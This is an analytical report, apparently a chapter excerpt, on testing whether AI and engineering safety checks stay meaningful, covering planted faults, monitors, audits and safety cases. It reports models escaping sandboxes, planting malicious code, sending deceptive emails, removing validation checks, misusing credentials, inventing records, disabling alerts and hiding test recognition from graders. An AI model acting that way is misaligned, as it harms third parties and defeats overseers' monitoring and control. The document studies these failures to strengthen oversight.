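Some tests will still use the internet. Irregular argues that a model cannot show its full hacking ability without it (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). Anthropic and the outside tester now decide such cases together by working out whether they can reliably detect when an unreleased model goes beyond its declared limits and stop the run.

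An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows why that condition is needed. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. The institute later said it had found no resulting harm. Verifying the configuration would have made no difference, because nobody had misconfigured anything. When testers deliberately allow internet access, safety depends on the model respecting its limits or on somebody stopping it in time, so testers have to check those assumptions instead.

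OpenAI has put high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it is building tools that use its own models to look for ways out. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies developed or expanded these monitors after studying the incidents, so the monitors will probably do better on those incidents than on future ones.

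More monitoring also gives people more alerts to dismiss. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the people who responded on 27 June would probably have had to stop the run, because they had already confirmed that the alert was real.

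## Methods for finding out whether a passing check still means anything

OpenAI, Anthropic and CrowdStrike learned that their checks were inadequate only after something had gone wrong outside the company. A team can look for such weaknesses earlier, most directly by planting a fault and seeing whether the checks catch it.

### Planted faults

In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to software, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the test suite on each altered copy. If every test still passes, the engineers have found a mistake that their suite would let through. If a mutation had deleted the comparison for the last field of CrowdStrike's template, all twelve automated test cases would still have passed, because each had a wildcard there. The engineers would have learned that they had never tested the field.

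In 2014, René Just and colleagues used 357 real faults from five open-source programs to examine whether mutations, which are small artificial mistakes, are a good substitute for real ones. For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the fault also tended to catch extra mutations. The other 27% had no such link to the common mutations, often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, which a small change can't imitate. Some mutations also leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so no test can catch them and someone has to identify them by hand.

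Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they missed one. This measures each screener's catch rate and makes targets less rare. Jeremy Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets afterwards, much as visible failures kept volunteers alert in the monitoring experiments. But screeners who see the same pictures often enough may learn to recognise those particular images, and a library of known weapons is a poor test of whether they would spot a new one.

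Planted faults also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose engineers plant 20 faults, and their checks find 12 of them along with 6 real faults. The checks found 60% of the planted faults. If they found the same share of the real ones, then:

real faults ≈ real faults found × planted faults / planted faults found = 6 × 20 / 12 = 10

About four real faults are still hidden. With only 20 planted faults, chance alone means the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would leave about two to ten faults hidden. The estimate depends even more on the assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

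| Share of real faults that the checks find | Real faults in total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the same as for planted faults | 10 | 4 |
| 40% | 15 | 9 |
| 20% | 30 | 24 |

Engineers can plant only faults they can think of, and they have probably written tests for many of those already. The estimated miss rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

It also fails when the checks find no real faults, because the formula then gives zero whatever the catch rate. In that case the catch rate itself is more useful. If 10% of versions are unsafe and 5% of safe versions fail, a version that passes checks with a 60% catch rate has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe. With a 95% catch rate, the chance is 0.6%.

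Replaying a recorded accident can test a monitor in the same way as planting a fault. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape. But this was a single trial, which a monitor that catches only half of such incidents would pass half the time.

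A real escape in September 2026 is better evidence, because nobody planted it. A model in training reached the internet through a fault in the DNS settings, which control how a computer looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The incident still can't give OpenAI a catch rate, because the company doesn't know how many escapes, if any, its monitors missed.

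### Expiry dates on evidence

A green cell on a dashboard looks the same whether the result is one day old or two years old. An expiry rule sets a date or an event after which the result no longer counts. Verizon found that fewer than a third of companies still fully met the payment card standard less than a year after passing, which gives some idea of how fast evidence can go out of date. If those companies lapsed at a steady rate, half had lapsed within eight months, so a certificate valid for a year would be wrong about most companies by the end of that year.

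A change in the system is often a better trigger for re-examining a check than a fixed date. For the 787's battery, the trigger could have been each redesign. For an AI model, it could be access to a new tool, a new group of users or a large rise in a capability score.

A result can lose weight gradually instead of counting fully on Friday and not at all on Monday. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, suggest letting uncertainty about a claim grow until new evidence arrives, though somebody has to choose how fast it grows.

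Expiry makes people repeat a test but doesn't make them improve it, so it would not have corrected the conditions of the 787's nail test. The pipeline also needs to treat an expired result as a failure. Otherwise a team can ignore it as easily as Silicon Valley Bank could leave a breached limit in place for years.

### Monitors on assumptions

Many of the false assumptions in the earlier cases would have been easy to monitor, such as the belief that a test machine was offline or that a security device was inspecting traffic.

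Noticing that an assumption exists is harder. Boeing never stated its belief that a short circuit would stay within one cell, so nobody could have monitored it. Herd and Heinemann describe Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy's method of going through a safety case, identifying what could prove each claim wrong, and using the answers to decide what to monitor while the system runs. People may find more hidden assumptions this way than by trying to list everything they believe, but they still have to imagine how a claim could fail.

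Relying on an AI model's test results means assuming that the model behaves in tests as it would in use. In training guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should track how often models recognise tests and should set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

A monitor of this kind usually relies on the model's written reasoning, so it reports nothing if a model recognises a test without writing that it has. Training could produce such a model by accident. If a grader reads the reasoning and penalises the model for discussing the test, the model may learn to omit the discussion and behave as before. The guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning during training.

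### Held-out, rotated and replayed tests

A held-out test becomes less reliable if a team keeps using it to choose between versions, because each choice partly favors versions with lucky scores. Rotating the questions restores some of the test's value and reduces the harm from leaked questions. It also makes scores from different months harder to compare, unless the team runs the old and new questions on the same version at least once.

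New questions can have the same gaps as the old ones if the same people write them. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* points out that developers usually build an evaluation with particular faults in mind and choose situations where those faults have occurred before. The results then reveal little about how often a fault will appear across all the ways people use a model.

The company's alternative is to take the questions from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes that a developer take a recent conversation with names and other identifying details removed, keep the opening turns, and have the new model write the next answer. A large random sample of such conversations should resemble ordinary use without anyone having to guess what that looks like.

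This makes coverage largely a problem of sample size, and the samples may have to be large. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a developer must replay about 30,000. A person or an automated grader then has to recognise the fault among those 30,000 answers. In April 2025, replayed conversations would very probably have contained plenty of flattery from the new GPT-4o, but OpenAI had no grader that counted it. The conversations also come from people using an earlier model, so they don't include whatever people will try once a new model can do more.

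Teams can use failures seen in use to write the tests they were missing. thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's evaluations had not captured while a limited number of staff were using it under supervision. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access.

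OpenAI reports that improvements on these new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging, because a test is only worth optimising if a better score means a safer system. But OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring at the time, so a more careful comparison is needed to tell how much the tests contributed. This way of renewing a suite also depends on a failure happening first, and a failure does much less harm in a small supervised trial than after a release to everyone.

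### Adversarial audit and OpenAI's three methods

An adversarial auditor tries to make a system fail instead of giving it a fixed list of tasks. OpenAI's post of 3 December 2026 describes how the company combines such audits with fixed tests and monitoring.

| Method | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Compare versions and show when an old fault has returned | Unknown risks, and faults that a model hides or shows only because it recognises the test |
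| Monitoring during training and use | Shows what models do in real work | Uses that nobody has tried yet, and faults that the monitor does not recognise |
| Adversarial audit | Finds faults that seldom appear in ordinary use | How often a fault occurs in ordinary use |

In OpenAI's audits, AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to leave a sealed environment to recover lost data, and invented records without telling the user. OpenAI also described an earlier internal case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because they arrived through Slack. Tests written in advance would be unlikely to cover a case like this.

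An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditors could have found a problem had there been one. OpenAI says that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. Planted faults can also measure how well auditors find problems. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a catch rate, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal.

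Outsiders can also audit the tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI and examine how well its internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They may find questions that don't measure what OpenAI thinks they measure, but six weeks is a short time to work out which questions are missing.

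OpenAI argues that the three methods together give stronger evidence than any one alone. This is right if they tend to miss different faults. If the same AI model grades the fixed tests, reads the transcripts and judges the audits, all three methods may miss a fault that the model can't recognise.

### Safety cases that update themselves

The methods so far produce results that a person must connect to a claim about safety. Some researchers want the safety case to make that connection automatically while the system runs.

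They build on an idea from UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating self-driving cars and other autonomous products. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a limit, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement goes outside the limit, the claim is false as stated, and somebody has to deal with it. Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of accidents, and others are leading, such as how often a car's software can't confidently identify an object. An ordinary dashboard might show the same numbers without linking each one to the claim it supports.

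Herd and Heinemann propose a way to revise confidence in a claim each time an indicator produces new results. They split an opinion about the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* good results and *s* bad ones:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The method was tested on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. Before the drive, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.96. During the drive, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time and records a violation whenever the software misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. After every ten frames, the method adds the new results to the old ones, then penalizes violations by moving some of the belief to disbelief.

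Suppose a claim starts with 18 good results and no bad ones, and the next window has 8 good frames and 2 violations. If the penalty moves a share of belief equal to the disbelief in the window's own opinion, the numbers change as follows.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim before the window | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The window on its own | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The claim after adding the results | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
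| The claim after the penalty | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Six windows without a violation would then bring belief back above 0.90. Herd and Heinemann chose this behaviour because they want confidence to fall at once and recover slowly. The drawback is that 0.72 is no longer a standard Bayesian estimate, so it works better as a warning level than as the probability that the software is safe.

The method also assumes that windows are independent. Two windows from the same stretch of road may show the same cones in the same light, and correlated tests like these can raise confidence faster than they should. Herd and Heinemann plan to work on this. Their simulator also provides the position of every cone. That information isn't available on a real road, so a car's monitor would need some other way to detect that the software had missed one.

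A poorly chosen indicator can give false assurance even in the simulator. The monitor's published logic counts a frame with no nearby cones as a good result, so confidence in the car's cone detection could rise on an empty road. Software that missed two out of five cones in every frame would also stay within the limit, so belief in the claim would keep rising. A better indicator would count only frames with cones and use a stricter limit, but the calculation doesn't show that either change is needed.

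*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies the idea of updating safety cases to language models. It proposes one tool to revise the safety case after each round of design or testing, another for regulators or accredited outsiders to check it, and a registry of approved versions. One reason to automate this work is that a company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice, so an approval that depends on the system staying the same could become outdated without anyone knowing.

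### What an indicator can notice that nobody listed

An indicator can detect a problem whose cause nobody thought of, as long as the problem affects something it measures. A count of how often drivers take over from a self-driving car will rise whether the reason is fog, a software bug or a new kind of road sign. Lagging indicators are particularly good at this because they measure harm or near misses directly, but they can detect a problem only after harm or a near miss has occurred.

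Passing checks can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody measures. If OpenAI had kept a self-updating safety case for GPT-4o in April 2025, good user ratings might have raised confidence in the update while the model's flattery got worse. A count of complaints could have revealed the problem after release, even without a category for sycophancy.

Herd and Heinemann mention work by Daniel Ratiu and colleagues that adds indicators to challenge the claim that the existing indicators are good enough. One such indicator could be the number of incidents that people reported before any existing indicator moved. If that number rises, the safety case is missing something, but a person has to find out what.

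### Criticism of AI safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that most safety cases for AI begin too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. In aviation, they write, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds at the engine are only one step in the argument.

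They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also criticise proposals to write a separate safety case for each stage of a model's development, because a choice in one stage can create a danger in another. A safety case covering an AI model's whole life might include a decision to limit what it learns about biological weapons in training, as well as a test of what it knows afterwards.

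AI developers can reasonably answer that their safety arguments have to rely more on testing than those in aviation do. An engineer can explain why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can yet explain in similar detail how a training decision will affect a language model's behaviour. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes, developers discover what a model can do after training it. But relying more on tests also makes the tests' weaknesses more serious, which supports part of the criticism.

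A safety case can cover a system's whole life and still provide only paper safety. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of experience, but its writers set out to confirm what they already believed.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This would move the safety argument to an earlier stage. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

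A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work. After one team writes the safety case, a member of another team looks for flaws in it, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The first team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders from research and safety and to the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

Once training has begun, a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. This is an expiry rule triggered by an event. OpenAI would also keep transcripts that nobody can alter, so that investigators can later check what a model did.

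The writers of a safety case usually want it to succeed, and a dissent report is a sensible way to address this. Its author has a reason to find problems, which the Nimrod's independent adviser may have lacked. But the author still works for the same company and may depend on the safety case team for evidence.

The proposal answers only part of the criticism from Feakins and his colleagues. It requires an argument before and during training, but The Indian Express notes that it covers only reinforcement learning, not the model's use inside or outside the company. OpenAI said in September that it was still putting the guidelines into practice, so there is not yet a record of how many runs a dissent report or veto has stopped.

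### Expert judgment against statistical rules

A veto lets a person overrule a set of good results, and there is strong evidence against allowing that. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules about, for example, whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would do well. The rules did at least as well as the experts in all but one of about 20 studies.

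William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies comparing expert judgment with fixed rules in 2000. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. The rules were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made little difference. They did worse relative to the rules when their evidence included an interview, which is a reason to worry about judging a new model from a few hours of conversation.

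Meehl described the main exception. Suppose a rule predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The rule ignores broken legs because they are too rare to have affected its data, so the person is right to overrule it. But people too often believe they have found such an exception. If the experts in these studies had overruled the formula only when they had such a fact, they would probably have done better.

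The evidence for rules applies best where somebody has checked the rule against many similar cases with known outcomes. A bank can check its VaR model against about 250 days of results a year. OpenAI had only a few earlier GPT-4o updates to compare, and nobody had shown that its scores predicted which updates would turn out well. Its dashboard was a set of measurements, not a tested rule of the kind Meehl studied, so his results give little reason to trust it over the testers.

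Expert judgment deserves the most weight when experts can name a fact that the checks leave out and explain why it matters. A company can test how reliable vaguer doubts are by asking testers to record a prediction before each release and comparing it with what happens. After enough releases, it could include these predictions alongside the test scores in its release rule, as research on prediction suggests.

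### What a veto costs

Suppose 100 versions pass all their tests, and ten of them have a serious fault. Three reviewers, working independently, each object to 40% of the faulty versions and 10% of the sound ones.

| Rule for blocking | Faulty versions blocked, of 10 | Sound versions blocked, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 4 | 9 |
| Any of three reviewers can block | 8 | 24 |
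| Two of three must agree | 4 | 3 |

Under OpenAI's proposal, any one reviewer can block a version. In this example, that rule stops most of the faulty versions but delays about three sound ones for each faulty one it stops. If investigating an objection takes two weeks, each fault caught comes with about six weeks of needless delay. The delay is well worth it if the fault could lead to an attack on another company, but not if it makes answers slightly too long. Requiring two objections nearly eliminates the false alarms but misses more than half of the faults.

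The benefit also depends on how independent the reviewers are. If all three read the same summary, they will tend to object to the same versions, so the second and third will catch few extra faults.

OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its new requirements slow the release of models. How much a delay matters depends on what else the company can offer. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argued that OpenAI could skip GPT-6.1 Astra without much loss because it had released its last flagship model less than a month earlier. Delaying a security update during an attack would be much harder to justify.

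A company can reduce the risk from bad judgment by letting reviewers block a version that passed its checks but not approve one that failed. Mistaken objections then delay the release, and nobody can approve a failed version just to meet a launch date. This rule needs an exception for checks that are wrong, like the SWE-bench tests that rejected correct answers. To keep the exception narrow, people with no stake in the release could repair the check, test it with planted faults and rerun it on the failed version.
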